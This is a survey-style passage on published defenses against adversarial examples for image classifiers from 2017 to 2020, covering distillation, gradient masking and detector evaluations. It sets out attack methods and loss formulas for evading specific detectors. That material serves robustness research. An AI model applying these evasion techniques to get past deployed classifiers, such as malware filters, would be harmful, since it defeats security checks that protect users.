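# Broken defenses against adversarial examples, 2017 to 2020

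## Adversarial examples and how a defense is tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The usual illustration is a photograph with a faint pattern added to its pixels. The picture looks the same to a person, but a neural network that had labelled it correctly now mislabels it, often with high confidence. Battista Biggio's and Christian Szegedy's groups described such attacks on neural networks in 2013. The problem extends beyond pictures. Malware authors can defeat a classifier if they can alter a file slightly so that it still works but the classifier labels it harmless.

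Researchers responded with defenses that retrain the network, clean up the image before classifying it, add randomness, or try to detect and reject adversarial examples. Between 2017 and 2020, a small circle of researchers retested more than thirty of these published defenses with attacks tailored to each one. Most of the defenses lost most or all of their reported robustness. The original papers had also tested the defenses, but their tests were inadequate.

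### What the attacker may do

Take a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ with true label $y$. The image is a list of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour channel. An adversarial example for $x$ is a second image $x'$ with

$$\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \ne y .$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make. An untargeted attack aims at any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims at a particular wrong label $t$ chosen beforehand, which is harder. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that people who attack defenses like to show targeted attacks, because success there implies success at the easier task. They say people who propose defenses should test against untargeted attacks, because a model that resists those also resists targeted ones.

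The subscript $p$ specifies how distance is measured. $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ, $L_2$ is Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. An $L_\infty$ limit therefore lets an attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, researchers usually set the $L_\infty$ budget to 8/255 (about 0.031), which is eight steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. The other common datasets are MNIST, with 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, with photographs in 1,000 classes. Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of these distances measures human perception perfectly. However, anyone can use them to check whether a given $x'$ lies within the budget.

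A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and may change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows nearly everything. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes that this attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the whole defense, but not the random values that the defense draws at test time. A black-box attacker works from the model's outputs or from a substitute model. Keeping the weights secret protects a model less than it may seem to, because an attacker who can only query the model can often train a good imitation of it and attack that.

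An attacker can also know the model without knowing that it is defended. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, included such an attacker, who targets the undefended model. They called this a zero-knowledge adversary, though "oblivious attack" is a plainer name. At the other extreme, an adaptive attack is designed for one particular defense after that defense has been fully specified. A defense has to withstand adaptive attacks to support a serious security claim.

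What the test finally yields is a number, the robust accuracy:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \Pr\big[\, f(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon \,\big].$$

Nobody can compute $R(\varepsilon)$ directly for a large network. Researchers instead report the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under some attack $A$, $\Pr[f(A(x)) = y]$. This value cannot fall below $R(\varepsilon)$, since $A(x)$ is only one of the images in the allowed region. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack can only lower it.

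### How tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to show why changing each pixel by 3% can change the model's output by much more than 3%.

Suppose a model computes a score $w^\top x$ and decides on one class if the score is positive and on another if it is negative. The attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$, none of whose entries may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size. The score moves by $w^\top \eta$, and the best choice is to push every input in the direction of its own weight, $\eta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. If the weights have average size $m$, the score then moves by

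$$\varepsilon\, m\, n .$$

A CIFAR-10 image has $n = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ inputs. With weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, each input changes the score by about 0.0003, and together they change it by $0.0314 \times 0.01 \times 3{,}072 \approx 0.96$. If the score was 0.5 and the model uses a logistic function to turn scores into probabilities, its confidence in the right class falls from 62% to 39%, and the predicted label flips.

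Random noise of the same size has far less effect because contributions with random signs mostly cancel. The typical change is $\varepsilon\, m \sqrt{n} \approx 0.017$, about 55 times smaller. A model can therefore handle grainy photos well and still fail on a pattern chosen to align with its weights. The effect also gets worse as images get larger, because $n$ grows while $\varepsilon$ stays fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits perturbed with a budget of 0.25. People can still read the perturbed digits because MNIST images are nearly pure black and white.

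Neural networks are nonlinear overall but roughly linear over short distances. Carlini and Wagner measured a network's score for the attacker's target class at points along the straight line from each natural image to its adversarial version. The score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

### The standard attacks

For a network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. Let $L(x, y)$ be the loss, a number that is large when the model does badly on $x$. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues treats the network as if it were linear and takes a single full step:

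$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient computation. At a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Relying on a single gradient also limits the method, since the gradient at $x$ describes the loss only near $x$ and a full step may overshoot or go in the wrong direction.

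Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats small steps instead and computes a new gradient after each. The version that became standard comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which also uses the resulting examples for adversarial training, that is, training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. The attack starts at a random point $x_0$ inside the allowed region $B$ and then repeats

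$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ returns the image to the allowed region. Under $L_\infty$, this means clipping each pixel. With a budget of 0.031, a pixel that started at 0.500 must stay between 0.469 and 0.531, and the attack resets it to the nearer limit whenever a step takes it outside that range. The attacker chooses the number of steps. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, continuing against each defense until the loss stopped improving.

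PGD fixes the budget and maximizes the loss. The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. It works on the logits $Z(x)$, the class scores that a network computes before a final function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. For a target class $t$ the $L_2$ version solves

$$\text{minimize}\quad \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

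The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, so it turns negative once the target's logit is the highest. The parameter $\kappa$ sets the margin the attacker wants. At $\kappa = 0$, the attack gains nothing from widening the margin once the target class is barely ahead. With a large $\kappa$, it continues until the network is very confident in the wrong answer. A binary search finds a constant $c$ that balances the two terms.

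Carlini and Wagner chose to use logits after comparing seven possible objectives, the best of which found adversarial examples about three times closer to the natural image than the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss and the one that earlier work had suggested most. They traced the problem to its gradient, which averaged about $2^{-20}$ near the natural image and about $2^{-1}$ near the adversarial one. A constant $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end.

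All of these attacks need gradients, but a transfer attack doesn't need them from the target. The attacker makes adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target. This works because different networks trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes, even when their training data differ. Higher-confidence adversarial examples transfer more often. When Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, the share of adversarial examples made on one network that also fooled the other rose steadily with $\kappa$ and came close to 100% at about $\kappa = 20$.

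### What a failed attack proves

Each of these attacks is a search for an adversarial example, and it can fail either because none exists or because the search was poor. A failed attack looks the same in both cases. Trying every allowed image is impossible, because with a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, which gives roughly $10^{3780}$ images.

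Athalye and colleagues describe an asymmetry in which an attacker needs only one way past a defense, while a defender has to show that none exists. A single valid adversarial example within the budget refutes the claim that a model is safe on that image. A thousand failed attacks don't prove the claim, though they may make it a little more plausible. Some researchers avoid this problem by proving lower bounds on robustness mathematically, but in 2016 Carlini and Wagner judged this much harder in practice, and most defenses of the period had only experimental support.

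An attack can fail even on a network with no defense. Carlini and Wagner attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and asked each attack to produce a randomly chosen wrong label. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, succeeded on only 51% of the images, even though they let it use whatever budget worked. An iterated version of the same method succeeded on 100%, as did their own attack. Someone who tested only with the one-step method could have concluded that the undefended network resisted about half of all attacks.

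A failed attack is still useful evidence about a defense if the attack was strong and the tester knows why it failed. Testers tended not to check why an attack failed, and defensive distillation is the classic example.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation is a way of training one network to imitate another, normally a small one to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defense by using two networks of the same size. The method relies on a softmax with an extra constant, the temperature $T$:

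$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}} .$$

A higher temperature makes the probabilities flatter. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, say 100, and records its output probabilities for every training image. For a sloppy handwritten 7, these might be 60% for "7" and 40% for "1". The defender then trains a second network at the same temperature, using these soft probabilities as labels instead of hard labels, and deploys it with the temperature set back to 1.

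Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation against an attack that picks out the most influential pixels and changes them drastically, altering at most 112 values. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on unaltered inputs changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The gradients that an attacker would follow shrank by factors of up to $10^{30}$, which they took as a sign that the network had become smoother and less sensitive to its input. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel) reported that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

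Papernot and colleagues argued for the smoothness by differentiating the softmax above with the logits held fixed. The derivative has a factor of $1/T$, so a higher temperature means smaller gradients. They expected the network's weights to preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature went back to 1, but said this step needed further analysis.

The step fails because training changes the logits. A network that has to produce confident answers after its logits are divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured an average total logit size of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the defender then sets the temperature back to 1, these larger logits are no longer divided.

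Suppose an ordinary network with two classes gives the correct class a logit 2 higher than its rival's. The rival then gets a probability of about 12%. If the logits are multiplied by 100, the lead becomes 200 and the rival's probability falls to about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$. These networks compute in 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent positive values below roughly $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores exactly 0 for the rival and exactly 1 for the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability, which is now $1 - 1 = 0$ for the correct class and $0 - 0 = 0$ for the rival, so an attack that follows this gradient does not change the input.

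In the original distillation paper, 7,908 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient below $10^{-40}$ after distillation, compared with 8 before it. These gradients were computed in 32-bit arithmetic, where values that small are effectively zero, so rounding explains them without the model being any smoother. Multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change which one is largest, so every image keeps its classification and the adversarial examples remain.

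In July 2016 Carlini and Wagner repaired the pixel-picking attack by dividing the logits by $T$ before computing the softmax and making two minor adjustments to how it chooses pixels. On distilled MNIST networks, the repaired attack produced the wrong label they wanted for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, under 5% of the image. It succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network. They cautioned that the comparison was slightly unfair because they had tuned the attack to distillation, but it gives no sign that distillation had made attacks harder.

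Their longer paper, posted a month later and published in 2017, broke distillation with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which works on the logits directly and so avoids the rounding in the softmax. The attack reached 100% success on distilled networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-10 under all three distances. It did need somewhat larger changes than on undistilled networks, with the average $L_2$ distance on CIFAR-10 with random targets rising from 0.33 to 0.60, but this was far less protection than had been claimed. Carlini and Wagner also found that raising the distillation temperature weakened the old attack without making the network less vulnerable. When they retrained distilled MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100, the old attack's success rate fell sharply as the temperature rose, as the original paper had reported, but the average distance to the new attack's adversarial examples was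 essentially unrelated to temperature (a correlation of −0.05).

Dividing the logits by $T$ should also have made the fast gradient sign method work, but it did not, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why. This did not make distillation secure, since other attacks succeeded every time.

### Gradient masking

Transfer attacks, which don't use the defended network's gradients, also broke distillation. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tried them on a distilled one. All of them transferred once the attack's confidence parameter $\kappa$ was raised to 40, twice the value needed against an ordinary network. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used the term gradient masking for defenses that leave a model without gradients useful to an attacker, although adversarial examples still exist. An attacker can usually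 find those examples on a smoother model of the same task and transfer them to the defended one. In the paper's experiments, a model defended against perturbations of 0.15 still misclassified up to 71.25% of the examples made on a substitute model, while one defended against perturbations of 0.3 withstood the same attack. A transfer attack can therefore expose masking, but a failed one doesn't show that the defense is robust. By May 2017, *Extending Defensive Distillation* had acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method, connected this with gradient masking, and proposed a modified version.

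With distillation, the masking was an accident of numerical rounding. Many later defenses produced the same effect through their basic design, for instance by passing the image through a step that has no derivative or by adding randomness. Athalye and colleagues call this special case of masking obfuscated gradients, and they found it in most of the defenses they examined from ICLR 2018, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Other papers also re-evaluated defenses in batches. Carlini and Wagner tested detectors in 2017, and Athalye and Carlini added a short note in April 2018 on two defenses from CVPR, a computer-vision conference. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated a newer set of defenses, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks by their own authors.

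| Re-evaluation | Dates | What they examined | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Preprint May 2017; AISec workshop, November 2017 | Ten detectors from seven papers | Evaded all ten |
| Athalye and colleagues | Preprint February 2018; ICML, July 2018 | Nine ICLR 2018 defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a proof | Found obfuscated gradients in seven; broke six of these completely and one partly |
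| Athalye and Carlini | Preprint April 2018 | Two CVPR 2018 defenses | Broke both |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Preprint February 2020; NeurIPS, December 2020 | Thirteen defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Circumvented all thirteen |

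## Detectors tested against attackers who did not know of them

By early 2017, researchers had proposed many ways to make a network classify adversarial examples correctly, and most of these, like defensive distillation, had failed. Several groups turned to detection instead, which looked easier. A detector only has to flag an altered picture of a cat as suspicious, so that the system can reject it, without working out that the picture shows a cat. Many researchers also expected adversarial examples to differ measurably from natural images, since an attack changes an image in directions that ordinary photographs rarely vary in.

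Researchers usually tested a detector with an oblivious attack and counted how many of the adversarial examples it flagged. Such an attack is not designed to avoid the traits the detector looks for. Carlini and Wagner tested the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on detection, using a stronger attack and also attackers who knew about the detector.

Evaluating a detector requires both its true positive rate, the share of adversarial examples it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of natural images it flags by mistake. A detector that flags every image has a perfect true positive rate, but it is useless because it also flags every natural image.

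### Ten detectors, three attackers

Three of the ten detectors use a second network or add outputs to the classifier itself. Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to tell natural images from adversarial ones. Metzen and colleagues did the same, but fed their detector values from the classifier's inner layers instead of the image.

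Three more detectors rely on principal component analysis, which rewrites each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much of the variation in the training images they account for, from most to least. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the last patterns carry unusual weight in adversarial examples. Bhagoji and colleagues discarded all but the first few patterns and classified what remained, so their method is a detector only in a loose sense. Li and Li applied the analysis to the network's inner layers and accepted an image only if every simple classifier in a chain accepted it.

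Grosse and colleagues also proposed a statistical test that compares a whole set of suspicious images with a set of natural ones. Another statistical test, from Feinman and colleagues, estimates how densely natural images of the predicted class surround a given image. Feinman and colleagues also proposed checking whether randomly switching off parts of the network (dropout) changes its answer. Li and Li's second proposal was to blur the image with a 3 by 3 average before classifying it.

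Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors against an oblivious attacker, a limited-knowledge attacker and a white-box attacker. The limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in use and how the defender trained it, but has neither its weights nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute and hopes that adversarial examples made against it transfer. All the attacks were targeted and used the $L_2$ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, so an attack succeeds only if it produces the wrong label that the attacker chose. "Distortion" in the table is the average $L_2$ distance between the natural image and its adversarial version. An arrow leads from the value for the undefended network to the value for the defended one. A dash means that Carlini and Wagner gave no separate result, usually because another test had already settled the question.

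| Detector | Oblivious attacker | White-box attacker | Limited-knowledge attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse: extra class | MNIST: caught 98.5% | MNIST: 100% success, distortion 2.05 → 2.26 | MNIST: 98% success, distortion 5.1 → 5.3 |
| Gong: separate network | MNIST: caught 98% | MNIST: 100% success, distortion 2.05 → 2.31 | Same result as for Grosse |
| Metzen: network on inner layers | CIFAR-10: caught 81% at 28% false positives | CIFAR-10: evaded, distortion 0.169 → 0.227 | 84% success, or 98% with 28% more distortion |
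| Hendrycks and Gimpel: late components | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: evaded by changing only early components | – |
| Bhagoji: early components only | – | MNIST: easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network | – |
| Li: components of inner layers | First stage caught 62% at 37% false positives (MNIST), 56% at 40% (CIFAR-10) | – | – |
| Grosse: comparison of two sets | Missed sets of 100 images (MNIST) and 10,000 (CIFAR-10) | – | – |
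| Feinman: density | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: evaded, distortion 2.05 → 3.81 | MNIST: evaded at the same distortion |
| Feinman: dropout | Caught 75% (MNIST), 95% (CIFAR-10) | 98% success; distortion 2.05 → 3.68 (MNIST), about five times higher (CIFAR-10) | MNIST: 90% success, or 98% at distortion 4.23 |
| Li: blurring | Undid 80% of low-confidence examples | Evaded with no extra distortion | – |

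Several detectors failed even against attackers who did not know of them. Metzen's detector caught 99% of examples made with the fast gradient sign method or the pixel-picking attack, both weak attacks by 2017. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack it caught 81%, and it also rejected more than a quarter of natural images. Part of this drop may come from the replication. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors without the original code, and they found Metzen's very sensitive to training settings, so 81% is the result for the best version they could train.

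Li and Li reported that the first stage of their chain caught 80% of attacks on ImageNet with no false positives. A chain is attractive when its first stage has no false positives, because each added stage can only reject more images. If the first stage does produce false positives, later stages add to them. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the complete detector rejected 92% of natural MNIST images and 98% of natural CIFAR-10 images. They did not repeat the ImageNet experiment.

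The set comparison gave the defender an unusually easy task, since the images in the suspicious set were either all natural or all adversarial. The test still found no significant difference between 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images and natural ones. Carlini and Wagner took this as a sign that statistical tests would not work without major changes. However, like Grosse and colleagues, they used a fast approximation of the test, and only the exact version is guaranteed to find any difference that exists.

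The extra class and the separate network did much better. On MNIST they caught nearly every oblivious attack, even from the strong method, and they caught targeted examples after being trained only on untargeted ones. On CIFAR-10, for which their authors made no claims, catching 70% of attacks meant rejecting 40% of natural images. Both defenses would have seemed successful on MNIST if they had been tested only against oblivious attackers.

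### Attacking the classifier and the detector at once

Grosse's network treats "adversarial" as one more output class, so Carlini and Wagner could use their ordinary attack in the white-box setting. They ran it on the retrained network with one of the ten real classes as the target. The attack succeeded every time and changed the images only about 10% more than before.

A separate detector is harder because the attacker has to satisfy two networks. Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single function that behaves like a classifier with one extra class. Let $Z_F(x)_i$ be the classifier's logit for class $i$, with $N$ classes in all, and let $Z_D(x)$ be the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector flags the image. The combined function $G$ keeps the classifier's logits for the $N$ real classes and gives the extra class the value

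$$G(x)_{N+1} = \big(1 + Z_D(x)\big)\, M(x),$$

where $M(x)$ is the largest of the classifier's logits.

Suppose the classifier gives "cat" a logit of 8 and "dog" a logit of 5, while the detector's logit is 0.5. The extra class gets $1.5 \times 8 = 12$, the highest value, so $G$ outputs "adversarial". An attacker who wants "dog" must make the dog logit exceed both the cat logit and the extra one. Say the attack reaches 9 for "dog", 7 for "cat" and −0.3 for the detector. The extra class drops to $0.7 \times 9 = 6.3$ and $G$ outputs "dog", so the classifier is wrong and the detector has accepted the image. As long as the largest logit is positive, the extra class wins exactly when the detector flags the image. The attacker can therefore run the Carlini-Wagner attack on $G$ as on any ordinary network.

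Other formulas would have the same property, but many of them would make the attack fail. As with cross-entropy earlier, no single constant $c$ works for a loss whose gradient changes by several orders of magnitude during the search. The detector's probability, an obvious choice, has this problem. Its slope is about 0.00005 at a detector logit of 10. At a logit of 0, where the decision flips, the slope is 0.25, about 5,500 times steeper. $G$ avoids this by using logits throughout, which keeps it close to linear. Carlini and Wagner stress that the obvious loss function often made a detector look much more robust than it was.

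They used $G$ to fool Gong's network and its classifier on every attempt. They also used it to defeat Metzen's detector, which raised distortion by 34%. This was the largest relative increase for any of the three detectors that use a second network, but distortion started so low that the altered images still looked identical to the originals.

### Loss terms for density and dropout

Feinman's density detector gives no logit to put into $G$. It works on $h(x)$, the output of the network's last hidden layer, where images of the same class tend to lie close together. For an image that the network assigns to class $t$, the detector computes

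$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $X_t$ is the set of training images of that class and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the influence of a training image fades with distance. A low value means that the image is unlike the rest of its supposed class, and the detector rejects it.

On CIFAR-10 the idea fails without any evasion. In 80% of cases the adversarial example had a higher density than the natural image it came from, so a detector that rejects low densities cannot separate the two. On MNIST the detector worked, and Carlini and Wagner had to add a term to the attack's loss:

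$$\ell_2(x') = \max\big(-\log K(x') - m,\; 0\big).$$

Here $m$ is the median of $-\log K$ over the training images. The term is zero once the adversarial example looks more typical than half of the training set, so the attack does not add distortion just to make it look more typical. Because $K$ shrinks exponentially with distance, the logarithm matters for the same reason as the logits in $G$.

Carlini and Wagner ran the attack in two stages, first finding an ordinary adversarial example and then modifying it until the detector accepted it, so that each stage could have its own constant $c$. To save time, they estimated the density from a random sample of 100 training images. This suggested that an attacker would not need the defender's data, and an attacker with a separate 5% of the training set did equally well. On MNIST, the white-box attack needed an average distortion of 3.81, the highest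 for any of the ten detectors and enough for people to begin to notice the changes. They explain the detector's partial success by noting that it is effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier on top of a network, a type of method already known to resist attacks on MNIST.

The dropout detector runs the network $L$ times with different units switched off and measures how much the output probabilities $F_r(x)$ vary:

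$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\|^2 .$$

If all runs give the same output, $U$ is zero. If half the runs assign probability 1 to one class and the other half assign probability 1 to another, $U$ is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. With a threshold of 0.02, the detector caught 96% of the weaker attacks on MNIST while flagging under 1% of natural images.

Carlini and Wagner first put $U(x)$ into the combined function in place of the detector's logit, and the attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the examples. They traced the failure to the gradient. $U$ uses probabilities instead of logits, so again no constant $c$ was suitable. They then dropped $U$ from the attack altogether. An image that every randomly thinned network assigns to class $t$ will automatically have low variation, so they sampled $K$ such networks and added up the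 usual attack losses:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x') .$$

This attack averaged over the defense's randomness and succeeded 98% of the time. Such averaging later became the standard way to attack randomized defenses. On CIFAR-10, distortion rose to 1.1, about five times the level for the undefended network. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, that is about five steps per value on the 256-step scale, a change people still cannot see.

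Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken. Because the attacker does not know which units will be off, randomness made the white-box attack nearly as hard as a black-box one, in which the attacker does not know the weights. Adversarial examples that transfer between CIFAR-10 networks need about four times the usual distortion. Carlini and Wagner considered randomization the most promising direction for further work, especially if someone could stop adversarial examples from transferring.

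### A difference that belonged to the dataset

When Carlini and Wagner repeated Hendrycks and Gimpel's principal component analysis on MNIST, they also found that natural and adversarial digits had the same weights on the early components and very different weights on the late ones. They then examined what the late components represented.

MNIST digits sit in the middle of a larger frame, so the pixels near the edge are almost always exactly zero. Because these pixels hardly vary, the analysis puts them in the last components. The last 74 of the 784 components account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training images. A typical attack changes every pixel a little, and any non-zero value near the edge stands out. The detector was in effect checking whether the border was still black. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the method found no difference between the clean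 and adversarial ones.

An attacker who knows this can avoid changing the late components. Bhagoji's classifier ignores those components, so every attacker is restricted to the early ones, and attacking it tests how much protection that restriction gives. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 versions that kept between 9 and 784 components. The best kept 25, and fooling it took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the version that kept all 784. But these were simple fully connected networks, and an ordinary convolutional network with no defense was both more accurate and harder to fool. When Carlini and Wagner projected images onto the early components and passed them to a convolutional network, the restriction gave no benefit, because the earlier gain had come from starting with a weak network.

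Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known property separated adversarial examples from natural images in general. Their ten cases support this conclusion for 2017 but don't show that no such property exists.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues proposed detecting adversarial examples by the local dimension of the data around them in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (ICLR 2018). They argued that density does not capture how an image's neighbours are spread out. Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by four, while doubling the radius of a four-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by sixteen. Counting the neighbours within two distances therefore gives an estimate of the dimension. If 10 training images lie within distance 1, then 40 within distance 2 would suggest two dimensions, and 160 would suggest four.

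Natural images are thought to occupy a thin, low-dimensional part of the space of all possible images. An adversarial example lies slightly outside it, with neighbours from several classes around it, so its local dimension should be higher. Ma and colleagues estimated the dimension from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\hat d(x) = \frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}.$$

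When all the neighbours are almost equally far away, as happens in high dimensions, the logarithms are close to zero and the estimated local dimension is large. In one illustration, a natural and an adversarial point had the same density of 0.92 but local dimensions of about 1.5 and 4.4. The detector estimates the local dimension at every layer of the network and combines the results with a simple linear classifier. It distinguished natural images from adversarial ones made by five attacks, generally better than earlier detectors.

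Ma and colleagues stated that they had used the attacks with default settings. They presented the method as a way of studying adversarial examples, not as a finished defense, and left attack confidence for later work. They also tried an adaptive attack that added a penalty on the local dimension to the loss, but it never succeeded. According to Athalye and colleagues, this attack failed because its gradient was misleading. The gradient points towards a better arrangement relative to the current nearest neighbours, but other training images become the nearest ones as the image changes.

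Athalye and colleagues made new adversarial examples on the undefended network instead of repairing that attack. They ignored the detector, but set the attack to continue until the network was highly confident in the wrong label. With perturbations limited to 0.015, about half the usual limit for CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 2%. The detector, which had been reliable only against attacks that stop as soon as the label changes, classified 97% of these examples as natural, compared with 98% of unaltered test images.

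Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) independently reached a similar result in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*. They varied the confidence of oblivious attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and also tried examples transferred from another network. Local intrinsic dimensionality had limits in both tests and did not work on the transferred examples. High local dimension may therefore be a by-product of certain attacks at certain settings, as Athalye and colleagues suggested, rather than a trait of all adversarial examples.

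### Adding weak defenses together

If each detector catches some attacks, several together might catch nearly all. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this on three combinations, each on about 100 images and against an attacker who knew everything about the defense.

Feature squeezing, by Xu and colleagues, classifies an image along with simplified copies of it. One copy has fewer colour levels, which should erase small changes to many pixels. In another, each pixel takes the median value of its neighbourhood, which should erase large changes to a few pixels. The system rejects the image if the predictions differ too much. Xu and colleagues tested it against attacks that were not designed to evade it. When the attacks were weak, it correctly classed 99.74% of images as natural or adversarial. Against Carlini-Wagner attacks, a simplified version of the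 detector reached 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10.

Reducing the number of colour levels involves rounding, which has no useful gradient, so Warren He and colleagues left the colour-reduced copy out of the gradient calculation and checked whether each intermediate image passed the detector. They repeated the search from many random starting points. The attack succeeded on every image, with an average distortion of 4.76 on MNIST and 0.601 on CIFAR-10. Median smoothing alone gave no protection, so nearly all the resistance came from the rounding.

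On CIFAR-10, fooling a classifier that used colour reduction alone took an average distortion of 0.945, more than fooling the full system that included it. When an image gets past the full system, the classifier makes nearly the same wrong prediction with and without colour reduction, so the image should usually fool colour reduction alone too. The higher figure is therefore probably due to a poorer search by the attack rather than a stronger defense. The average distortion an attack finds is only an upper bound on what an attacker needs, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

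The second combination, by Abbasi and Gagné, joins a general classifier with specialists that each cover only some of the classes. It uses 21 networks for the ten digits of MNIST. Warren He and colleagues attacked it by summing the attack losses over every network that covered the target class. This produced unanimous wrong answers for every image, with 81% more distortion than fooling a single network required.

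For the third, they combined Gong's detector, Metzen's detector and Feinman's density test, which were not designed to work together. They reused the function $G$, replacing the detector's logit with the highest of the three detectors' logits. Distortion on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18 but remained invisible.

He and colleagues attribute this result to adversarial examples transferring between detectors. Of the examples made to evade Gong's detector, 43% also evaded Metzen's, and 51% of those made to evade Metzen's also evaded Gong's. More than 90% of each kind evaded the density test, but that test barely works on CIFAR-10 anyway. Examples made to evade the density test fooled the other two detectors only about a fifth of the time. The detectors therefore miss some of the same examples, but far from all of them. The stronger reason for the failure may be that an attacker can optimize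 against all three at once.

*ATHENA (2020)* later defended ensembles. It conceded that two or three image transformations are too few to stop every kind of attack, but argued that the weak defenses in a large and varied collection can complement one another. He and colleagues did not test such a collection, although their method of summing losses can be applied to any number of networks whose gradients the attacker can compute.

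### MagNet and the secret copy

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, argued that detectors trained on adversarial examples learn to recognize one attack, so they trained theirs on natural images only. MagNet uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on natural digits reconstructs them well and anything else badly, so a large reconstruction error marks an image as suspicious. Images that pass this test go through another autoencoder, the reformer, which is meant to move them closer to natural images before they reach the classifier.

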